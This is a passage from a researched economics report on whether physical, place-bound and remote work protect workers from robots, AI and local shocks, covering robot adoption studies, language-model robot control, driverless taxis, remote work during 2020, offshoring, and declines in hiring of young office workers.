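| Fixed production line | Very little | A scrapped part or a stopped line | Routine for decades in welding and painting |
| Warehouse picking | Fixed building, many different goods | A broken or missing item | Robots carry shelves and pick some items |
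| Driving | A lot, but with shared rules and good maps | A death | Commercial taxi services in some cities |
| Plumbing | Every building differs, and pipes are out of sight | A flood | Almost none on site |
| Nursing | Every patient differs, and can change within an hour | A death | Some monitoring, lifting and paperwork |

Warehouses are the closest of these to a factory. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had a million robots, many of which bring shelves to workers who pick out the goods. That year it also introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that could handle about three quarters of the item types in its warehouses. People still have to pick the rest, but a warehouse needs fewer pickers when robots take most of the easy items.

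Plumbers find faults as well as fix them, and a language model can already help with the diagnosis by suggesting causes from a photograph and a description. This may affect pay, because less experienced people could do work that used to need years of practice. Someone still has to make the repair by hand and be willing to cut into a wall without knowing what is behind it.

Nursing combines office paperwork with physical work as varied as a trade's. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes an article by Samuel Greengard, which reports that Japanese care facilities tried out robots for several weeks and found that staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and typically stopped using the robots within days. Longer use has gone better. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) compared Japanese nursing homes, using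 regional differences in subsidies to separate the effect of robots from existing differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff, but the monthly pay of regular nurses fell.

### What industrial robots did to local employment

The best evidence on what happens when physical work is automated comes from factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied 722 US *commuting zones*, groups of counties within which most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They could not simply compare areas that bought many robots with areas that bought few, because a struggling factory might buy robots for the same reasons that it cuts staff. They therefore calculated how exposed each area was from the industries it already had:

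$$E_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci} P_i$$

Here $\ell_{ci}$ is the share of area $c$'s jobs in industry $i$, and $P_i$ is the growth in that industry's robots per thousand workers beyond what its rising output would explain. $P_i$ is measured from robot adoption in five European countries, which reflects advances in the technology and can't be a reaction to economic trouble in a US area such as Detroit.

Suppose car makers added 8 robots per thousand workers and other employers added none. A town with 30% of its jobs in car making would have an exposure of 2.4 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 5% would have an exposure of 0.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with other areas. Because the first town's exposure is higher by 2 robots per thousand workers, its employment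 rate would fall by about 0.8 percentage points and its wages by about 1.5%, relative to the second town.

The national effect was smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because cheaper cars benefit buyers elsewhere. If 60% of adults work, there are about 1,670 adults for every thousand workers, so the employment figures amount to roughly 6.5 jobs lost per robot locally and 3.3 nationally. The local figure is more reliable because the national one depends on a model of trade between areas. Both also depend heavily on the car industry, which owned more than a third of the robots.

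Studies of other countries have found different effects on total employment. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots had no effect on total local employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014, because job gains in business services offset losses in manufacturing. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito) estimated that in Japan one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%. Some of these gains may come at competitors' expense. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French firms that bought robots grew, while employment in their industries fell as rivals lost business.

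These studies agree more about who bears the losses than about how many jobs robots destroy. In the German data, factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a new occupation, and the whole decline in manufacturing jobs came from firms hiring fewer young people. In the United States, the losses stayed in particular places. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, by Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, found that areas exposed to robots lost population mainly because fewer people moved in, rather than because residents left. A worker in a physically tied job can therefore lose it and, since local wages also fall, have much less chance of finding a similar one nearby.

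### What robots could do by late 2026

Those factory robots repeated programmed movements, while newer ones respond to what their cameras show. The test closest to a real job took place at Mercedes-Benz, where humanoid robots from the company Apptronik used Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in images and instructions and produces movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind. The robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

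Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the test included or how fast the line was running, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket and a container holds ten, about a third of the containers would have at least one mistake ($1 - 0.96^{10} = 0.34$). At one bracket every ten seconds, somebody would have to correct about 14 errors an hour. The robots handled one kind of part in a setting built for the purpose, so the result doesn't show how well they would work in a stranger's kitchen. Google presents the work as a way to free technicians for complex assembly, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

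Results for the previous model, released in July, give a better idea of which movements are hard. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists them:

| Task | Robot hand | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Precise insertion | Two-finger gripper | 89.6% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-finger gripper | 74.2% |
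| Tying a bin bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |

Removing a bulb is much easier than fitting one, because fitting it requires lining up the thread first. Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. Even if it doubled the dustpan result, the robot would still fail more than a third of the time. The new model is also 20% to 30% faster, but a gain of that size won't close a large gap. Google DeepMind (2026) had acknowledged in July that its robots needed to move faster.

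### Language models as robot controllers

In September 2026, people began to control robots with GPT-6 Astra, a general language model not specially trained for robotics. This eases the data problem, because the model can apply what it learned from text and images to tasks nobody has demonstrated. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an employee on OpenAI's robotics team gave the model a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and that after five iterations it produced an impressive painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

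The language model usually decides only where the robot's hand should go next, and conventional software calculates the joint angles needed to get it there. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints themselves but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers trained beforehand. Speed is part of the reason. When Astra had to send commands to a four-legged robot 50 times a second, the model could not keep up, and the robot ran for five seconds, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In other tests with a robot arm, Astra put a block into a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20.

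Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts on a test by the robotics company XDOF, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Two-armed robots tried each of 16 tasks 30 times, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model could tie a knot in a rope and unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The test used physical robots, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation. However, the robots stayed at a fixed workstation, and models in general still do much worse with tools and flexible materials than with simple grasping.

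*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduces a test in which language models control the whole body of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The test has ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of the 100 episodes. However, the models had already practised these tasks, and the success count doesn't measure how long the tasks took or what the computing cost. The robot was also simulated, so its falls could not injure anyone.

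The company Playground, which evaluates robot models, combines many such tests into one index. Its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the top system's odds of beating an older reference model, π0, rose more than ninefold in three months, to 104 to 1. That is an increase in its chance of winning from roughly 92% to 99%. A more useful figure is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. On five long-running benchmarks, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

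### Driverless taxis

Autor, Levy and Murnane classed city driving as a non-routine task in 2003. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), but outside reports put it at about 4,000 cars.

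Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If a full-time driver completes 80 rides a week, that is the work of about 4,500 drivers. Around 800,000 people drove for ride-hailing apps in the state in 2025, many of them part-time, so Waymo has replaced at most a small part of their work so far.

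Ride counts leave out the cost of empty miles and of the remote staff who help Waymo's cars. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, though the state's air regulator put the share for human drivers at about 39% in 2018. Waymo also chooses and maps its cities before it opens, so its record there is weak evidence of how its cars would handle a farm track in winter. Delivery drivers have some extra protection because a self-driving car can't carry a washing machine up the stairs.

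Like industrial robots, driverless taxis affect one place at a time. Drivers in Phoenix have competed with them for six years, but the taxis may not reach small towns for many more.

### How long the protection may last

Playground's projection is the most aggressive of the forecasts. It says that if progress continues at its pace since September, within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, in minutes and for about $12 each. The evidence for this is partly thin, because much of the jump came from two language models released in the autumn, and the next releases may not bring another. The system would also cost more than a person paid $30 an hour, who costs $1 for a task that takes two minutes.

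Companies that plan to use robots have made their own forecasts. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid more than 600,000 US hires by 2033 while the company sold twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. Waymo reportedly aims for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). These forecasts are more informative than a benchmark projection because the companies are committing money, though both have an interest in sounding ambitious to investors.

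The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the best-known sceptic, argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that people depend on touch, with about 17,000 sensors in the skin of each hand, and that training robots on video leaves this out. Results since then have partly contradicted him. The designer of the humanoid test in Scientific American also thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force, but robots then did both with cameras alone, and he now thinks he "wildly underestimated what's possible". Brooks had also said that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way", yet language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index. In September, Astra fitted a puzzle piece in only two of 20 attempts, the kind of failure Brooks's argument would lead us to expect, but the leading system has since improved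 most on precision tasks.

Others expect slow adoption even if robots gain the necessary skills. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that the world would have more than a billion humanoid robots by 2050, but that adoption would stay slow until the mid-2030s because of cost, regulation and public acceptance as well as technology. At IROS 2026, a major robotics conference, most participants expected general language models and specialized robot models to share the work, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). The article lists delay, computing costs, precision and two-handed coordination as Astra's weak points. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* accepts similar limits, especially for safety-critical work, but its author suspects that engineers will overcome them.

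Manufacturing also limits how quickly robots can replace workers, because every robot has to be built, while new software can reach a million users in a day. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. If all of them had gone to the United States and each had eliminated 3.3 jobs, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate, the country would have lost about 1.8 million jobs, or roughly 1% of US employment. This limit will loosen over time, because factories can expand and a general-purpose robot might replace more people than a welding arm did.

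The protection is therefore likely to end at very different times for different jobs. Warehouse pickers and city taxi drivers may have only a few years before firms need noticeably fewer of them, because they work in places that suit machines and large companies have already paid to develop the technology. Nurses and plumbers probably have much longer, although displaced office workers may compete with them before robots do. To replace a plumber, a robot would have to be able to do the work, cheap enough to sit idle most of the week, and reliable enough for someone to insure it against water damage.

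## Does being able to work from anywhere protect workers from shocks to one place?

Remote work protects people well when a shock closes their workplace for a few weeks or months. In spring 2020, occupations that people could do from home lost jobs at just over a third of the rate of other occupations. Remote work helps less when a whole region declines over many years, because only about one in eight full-time US employees works entirely from home. It does not protect people whose occupation is shrinking everywhere, or whose employer finds someone cheaper in another city or country.

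### Job losses in spring 2020

The pandemic tested the claim on a large scale. *Ability to work from home*, an article in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Monthly Labor Review, used O\*NET to sort occupations by whether people could do them at home and compared employment in February and April 2020.

| Change in employment | Could work at home | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Industries most exposed to the shutdown | −22.1% | −41.5% |
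| All other industries | −6.7% | −14.6% |
| All industries | −7.7% | −21.2% |

Part of the gap comes from the industries people worked in. The figures imply that about a quarter of those who could not work at home were in the most exposed industries, such as restaurants and travel, compared with about one in 15 of those who could. With the same mix of industries as people who could work at home, those who could not would have lost about 16% of their jobs instead of 21%. Industry therefore explains a little over a third of the gap, and the rest is between people in the same broad group of industries. In the information industry, for example, which includes publishing and telecoms, employment fell by 37% in occupations that people could not do at home and by 2% in those that they could.

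An employer still needs income to keep its remote staff. A quarter of the leisure and hospitality jobs that could be done remotely also disappeared, probably because a hotel without guests needs fewer people to handle its bookings and accounts.

Other studies found effects in the same direction. Pew Research Center found that jobs that may not be possible to do remotely accounted for 90% of the first fall in employment, about 2.6 million jobs. Beland, Brodeur and Wright (2023) committed to their analysis plan for *The short-term economic consequences of COVID-19* in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. They found that the pandemic did less harm to people who could work remotely and to essential workers. Supermarket and hospital jobs are tied to a place, but they were fairly safe as long as the place stayed open and people still needed it.

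The pandemic was an unusually favourable test for remote work because the danger came from being near other people, which working from home reduces. A flood, by contrast, can close an accountant's office and cut off the power at the accountant's home. The pandemic also struck everywhere at once, so it can't show what happens when only one town declines.

### Why jobs with local customers fall with the local economy

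A hairdresser's income depends on what other people in the town earn. Economists often describe this by dividing a town's income into money that arrives from outside, $X$, and money that residents earn by selling services to one another. If residents spend a share $s$ of their income on local services, total income $Y$ is

$$Y = X + sY, \quad \text{so} \quad Y = \frac{X}{1-s}$$

Suppose a town brings in $100 million a year from outside and $s$ is 0.4. Total income is then about $167 million, of which $67 million goes to people such as hairdressers and waiters. If a factory closes and outside income falls by $20 million, total income falls by $33 million. People who never worked at the factory bear $13 million of the loss. The example leaves out unemployment benefits, which reduce the loss, and people moving away, which increases it.

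A software developer who lives in the town but works for a company in another city is part of $X$. The factory's closure doesn't affect the developer's pay, which helps to support the hairdresser but doesn't depend on the hairdresser's business.

In *The Geography of Remote Work*, Althoff, Eckert and colleagues (2021) studied four industry groups in which 79% of jobs can be done remotely: information, finance and insurance, professional services, and the management of companies. In 2020, workers in these industries lost similar numbers of hours in large and small cities, while other workers lost more hours in large cities than in small ones. By January 2021, people outside the four industries who lived in the denser half of the country made up 41% of US workers but accounted for almost 60% of the hours lost, about twice as many per worker as everyone else.

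Dense cities also had earlier outbreaks and stricter lockdowns, which could explain the difference. Althoff and colleagues therefore compared neighbourhoods within the same city and month. Visits to restaurants, hotels, bars and barbers fell more where more residents worked in the four industries. For New York in April 2020, they estimated that visits fell about 38% in a neighbourhood with no such residents and at least 80% on the Upper West Side. Some residents had left the city and others were staying at home. Remote work protected professionals' jobs but reduced demand for the local workers who served them.

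### When a region loses its factories

Competition from Chinese imports is the best-studied lasting local shock in the United States. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that adjustment in the affected places was "remarkably slow", with wages and labour force participation still depressed years later. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracks both the places and the individual workers over a longer period, from 2000 to 2019.

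They measured each area's exposure using the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, a method similar to the one Acemoglu and Restrepo used for robots. The table shows their results as numbers of jobs in an area with 100,000 working-age residents in 2000, compared with an area one standard deviation less exposed, which is a typical gap between areas.

| Difference from the less exposed area | By 2010 | By 2019 |
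|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −840 | −1,380 |
| Other jobs | +520 | +3,490 |
| All jobs | −320 | +2,110 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 points | −1.0 point |

The exposed places had regained their lost jobs by 2019, after more than a decade, but their employment rates were still lower. Jobs could recover while the rate stayed lower because the working-age population also grew by about 5% relative to less exposed places. If 70,000 of 100,000 working-age residents had jobs at the start, adding 2,110 jobs and 5,000 residents would lower the employment rate from 70% to 68.7%. The estimates for all jobs in 2010 and for the employment rate in 2019 are imprecise enough that the true effects could be zero.

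The new jobs mostly went to new workers, including many who had been under 18 in 2000 and immigrants in their first US jobs. More than half of the extra jobs paid wages in the bottom third nationally. The people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were nearly as likely to have a job in 2019 as manufacturing workers from less exposed areas, but more of them had moved into local service jobs and fewer had reached well-paid jobs.

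They were also less likely to be working in another area. Economists had expected people to leave places with fewer jobs. Falling house prices may be one reason they stayed. Remote work could help most in this situation, since it could bring distant jobs to people who don't move. But 78% of manufacturing workers in 2000 had no college degree, and people without one work remotely much less. In 2026, people with a high school education or less worked 19% of their full days at home, compared with 31% for those with a four-year degree.

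Some physically tied jobs did well in the exposed places, especially in health care and education. Autor and colleagues suggest that as former factory workers retired, Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programmes, brought in outside money that paid for their care. A nurse whose patients are on Medicare therefore depends much less on the local economy than a hairdresser does, although both have to work in person.

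### How many people can live wherever they like

Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* that Americans worked at home on 26% of workdays in July 2026, up from 5% in 2019. Their monthly online survey probably overrepresents people who are comfortable with technology, so the true figure may be a little lower.

The share of days worked from home averages one in four but varies widely between workers. Over the year to August 2026, 12% of full-time employees worked entirely from home, 26% split the week between home and their employer's premises, and 62% worked entirely on site. In a short disruption, remote work can protect the 38% who already do some of their work at home and could probably do more. In a region's slow decline, it mainly protects the 12%, because hybrid workers still have to live near an employer and would need another one nearby if theirs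 left.

Remote work is less common in job advertisements than in existing jobs. In the US postings that Hansen and colleagues classified, the share offering at least one remote day a week rose from about 3.5% in 2019 to between 9% and 10% in mid-2026. The share rose from about 2% to nearly 17% in the United Kingdom, and reached between 9% and 10% in Canada and Australia. Some employers allow remote work without advertising it, so these figures understate how many new staff can work remotely. They still suggest that someone who loses a remote job may struggle to find another.

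The chance of getting remote work also depends on the city and the employer. Late in 2025, about a quarter of job postings in Boston offered remote work, compared with about 5% or less in Savannah and Miami Beach. Among occupations that Dingel and Neiman classed as possible to do from home, the share of postings offering remote work averaged 16% in 2025 and ranged from almost nothing to 59%. Employers in the same industry, hiring for the same kind of job, also differed widely in the remote work they offered. An occupation that can be done from home therefore lets a worker move away only if an employer agrees to remote work.

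More people now live far from their employers. David Deming notes in Forked Lightning that fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019, while more than 12% of new hires do today. His figures match those in *The New Geography of Labor Markets* (Akan, Barrero and colleagues, 2025), which used records that link employees to their employers and found that the average distance between home and work rose by more than 70% between 2019 and 2024. It rose most for people in their thirties and forties, for the highly paid, and in finance, information and professional services, groups that include few former factory workers.

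Living far from an employer also carries a risk. Akan and colleagues found that employers treat distant employees as "a more flexible margin of adjustment", meaning they change the number of distant staff more readily when their needs change. A remote worker in a declining town is less exposed to the local decline, but may be among the first to lose their job if the employer struggles.

### The cities most exposed to AI

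Jobs that people can do remotely are concentrated in large cities. In the densest US cities, people could do about 45% of jobs from home, and those jobs account for about 65% of all pay. In the least dense areas, people could do a little over 20% of jobs from home. Althoff and colleagues trace most of the difference to the four industry groups they studied. When they accounted for how many people worked in those industries, the link between density and remote-capable work shrank by about 90%.

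These cities kept most of their office jobs through 2020, but AI could threaten those same jobs. When an occupation shrinks everywhere, the places where many people work in it are hurt most. Gallacher's city averages suggested that cities with a lot of remotable work nearly always have high AI exposure too.

Earlier automation mostly disrupted small towns with less educated workers, for instance in the South and the industrial Midwest, according to Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*. GlobeSt's *Generative AI Impact on Workforce Varies Widely by Region* (2025), which reports on Brookings research, lists San Jose, San Francisco, Durham in North Carolina, New York and Washington among the metropolitan areas with high exposure to generative AI. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties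 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and attributes this to the kinds of jobs people do there, not to their politics.

If AI eliminated one in ten remotable jobs nationwide, the densest cities would lose about 4.5% of their jobs and 6.5% of their pay, while the least dense areas would lose about 2% of their jobs. Restaurants and barbers would then lose customers, as they did in 2020. Most of the professionals who stopped going out in 2020 kept their salaries and could start spending again, but people who lost their jobs to AI could not, so this loss might last.

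This illustrates how the damage would spread, but high exposure may instead bring a city higher pay and more work. San Francisco, one of the most exposed places, is home to several leading AI companies, so some of the gains will go there too. The growth of long-distance remote work also reduces the local effect a little. If a New York firm closes a department and an eighth of its staff live elsewhere, New York doesn't bear the whole loss.

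### When the job can move to another country

The economist Alan Blinder made the best-known argument that remotable work is vulnerable to offshoring in a 2006 essay in Foreign Affairs. He divided services into those that providers must deliver in person and those that can travel electronically with little loss of quality. He did not think education would determine which workers were safe, since taxi drivers and airline pilots both have to be in the vehicle, while typists and financial analysts can both send their work from India. In a 2009 paper, he estimated that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable within a decade or two.

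Blinder's estimate is the forecast mentioned at the start. Most of the jobs it classed as vulnerable were still growing a decade later. He had measured which jobs could move abroad, but many stayed because moving them had drawbacks. A colleague in Bangalore may be asleep when a question comes up in Chicago, may not know why a client is annoyed, and may lack the licence to sign the result.

Richard Baldwin argued in *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019) that these costs were falling. He used the word *telemigration* for living in one country and working in an office in another. Wages for similar work differ several-fold between countries, so even a modest improvement in communication could make a foreign worker worth hiring. He expected the improvement to come from better video calls, online marketplaces for freelancers, and machine translation.

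The pandemic then gave firms in rich countries a reason to learn how to manage people they never met. A manager who can run a team spread across Ohio and Oregon has solved many of the problems of running one that includes Argentina. Americans are living farther from their employers, which shows that firms have learned to manage remote workers within the country. This is weaker evidence about foreign hiring, which also involves different laws, taxes and time zones.

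Employment in the main offshoring destinations grew after 2020. The industry association in the Philippines, where many call centres serve American customers, counted about 1.7 million workers in 2023 and 1.82 million in 2024. In India, the trade body Nasscom counted in 2024 about 1.9 million people in the offices that foreign companies run for their own software, finance and support work. Both associations promote the industry, and their totals don't show how many of the jobs would otherwise have been in the United States. The totals fit Baldwin's forecast better than the idea that offshoring had stopped growing.

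### Whether AI replaces the offshored worker too

Offshored work should be easy for AI to take over. A firm that sends work abroad has usually already separated it from other tasks, written instructions for it, and chosen a way to measure the results. In Garicano's terms, it is a weak bundle. But the people who do it earn low wages, so firms save less by replacing them.

Suppose a person takes ten minutes to resolve a customer's request. Each request then costs $5.00 with a US agent who costs $30 an hour, and $1.50 with an agent in the Philippines who costs $9 an hour. AI can attempt each request for $0.50, and a person handles those it fails to resolve. Using AI saves money only if its cost per request is less than the share of requests it resolves multiplied by the cost of a person handling one.

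| Cost per request | Person alone | AI resolves half | AI resolves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agent | $5.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Philippine agent | $1.50 | $1.25 | $0.65 |

When AI resolves half of the requests, it saves 40% in the United States and 17% in the Philippines. The firm's cheapest choice is still a Philippine agent with AI, so a US agent could lose the job to that combination. When AI resolves 90%, moving the remaining work abroad saves only $0.35 per request, compared with $3.50 before AI. A firm might then prefer to keep the difficult cases at home, though it would need only a tenth as many people to handle them. The prices are invented and leave out the cost of angering customers when the software fails them.

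AI initially helped offshored workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more requests per hour, and the less experienced ones gained the most. Such a tool makes foreign agents closer substitutes for American ones, as Baldwin expected of machine translation. It also lets fewer agents handle the same number of requests.

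Some firms then used AI in place of customer service agents. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna, which had contracted out most of its customer service, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The following year its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The reversal is more credible than the announcement, because Klarna wanted to look advanced to investors.

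The evidence for software is less clear. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason. An IT contractor has a reason to deny this, because clients who thought AI was doing the work would ask for lower prices.

These cases and the employment totals predate the AI agents of 2026. Freelance work gives a more recent indication. Baldwin expected many telemigrants to find clients on online marketplaces, and the projects in the Remote Labor Index came from freelancers on one of them. The best agent can now finish 41% of those projects. A client who might have paid a designer in Manila $200 can try an agent first. The client's instructions already have to be complete enough for a stranger on another continent, so they are probably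 complete enough for an agent too.

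## Did AI or remote work cut the hiring of young office workers?

AI and remote work probably both cut the hiring of young office workers, but they seem to have affected different people. Remote work is the better-supported explanation for young graduates' trouble finding work up to 2025. AI probably explains more of the losses in clerical and customer service jobs, where many young people without degrees start work. Nobody has measured the two effects separately with much confidence, because most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. The studies agree more closely that employers hired fewer young people. Most of the evidence shows no rise in layoffs among them and no fall in total employment.

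### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which processes payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would stand at 110% of their 2022 level, and they actually stand at 89%:

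$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.19$$

This 19% shortfall is the study's headline figure. Nearly half of it reflects growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Employment of experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A general slump in demand for software or customer service should have hurt them too, so the cause is probably related to being new to the work. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

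### Why AI might replace beginners first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, such as the tax rules a new accountant learned from textbooks, and makes experienced workers more productive because much of what they know is tacit.

To test this, the economists scored each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score reflects how much formal education the job requires, along with taught content such as mathematics and law. The tacit score reflects work experience and on-the-job training, along with activities such as coaching others and resolving conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely more on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in jobs that rely more on tacit knowledge. Once the economists account for the share of workers with a college degree, only the tacit knowledge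 result remains statistically significant.

Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude give more direct evidence. In some uses people hand a task over to the AI, and in others it helps them do the task. Where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment fell by about 10% among 22- to 25-year-olds, 4% among those aged 26 to 30 and almost nothing among those over 50. Where AI mostly helped people, employment of young workers did not fall, and employment of people aged 41 to 49 rose slightly. Remote work alone would not obviously produce that pattern.

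### How much of the gap survives other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after accounting for other causes. The table shows the difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, in percentage points. One sample contains firms that ADP's records cover from 2018, and the other adds firms that joined by 2021.

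| Accounting for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job at home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote work in postings and degrees | −8.0 | −5.1 |

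Accounting for remote work makes little difference here, but accounting for education cuts the gap by half or more. With education included, the estimate is only weakly significant in the first sample and not significant in the second.

The education result can be read in two ways. Students who spent part of 2020 and 2021 in online classes may have started work less well prepared, which would reduce hiring for jobs that require degrees even without AI. In that case, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. Alternatively, AI may threaten those jobs because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. Education can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

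The gap between more and less exposed jobs also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers, office clerks and receptionists. Poor supervision over video can't explain why employers hire fewer young receptionists. Remote work could still play a part, though, because employers whose staff work from home need fewer people at the front desk.

Two other problems affect the size of the gap. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on other jobs during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30, so roughly 13 points of the decline only reversed the earlier gain. The payroll sample, which covers ADP's clients, also differs from the country as a whole. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points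 in the payroll sample. Within professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points, so the payroll result is more trustworthy for office industries than for the whole economy.

### Feedback that remote beginners miss

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) argue in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* that remote work reduced the hiring of young graduates. They use the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, while the rate for experienced graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. The rise came from occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, where young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point. In other occupations, such as mechanical engineering, the unemployment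 gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 and soon returned to normal.

The economists estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because so many of them work in occupations that can be done remotely. Unemployment rose by 0.6 points, so that would be about four in every thousand young graduates in the labour force. They describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. It counts the effect of anything else that hurt young people in those occupations after 2020, such as the slump in technology hiring, as an effect of remote work, so the true share may well be lower. The timing is harder to dispute, since the gap opened during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. The gap also remains when they compare occupations with the same AI exposure.

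They also worked with a Fortune 500 company to find out why employers might avoid beginners. Engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their code. Even a short distance reduced that feedback sharply, and younger engineers lost the most. When the offices closed and everyone worked alone, those who had sat beside their teammates produced better work than those who had not.

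The company's hiring followed the same logic. While its offices were closed, it hired fewer inexperienced people. When they reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except for teams spread across several sites, where it kept choosing experienced people. Both kinds of team faced the same economy, so this is good evidence that distance affected hiring. This is only one company, though, and engineers' written code reviews make feedback unusually easy to count. Remote openings can also attract applicants from the whole country, which makes experienced people easier to find, so training may not be the only reason for the pattern.

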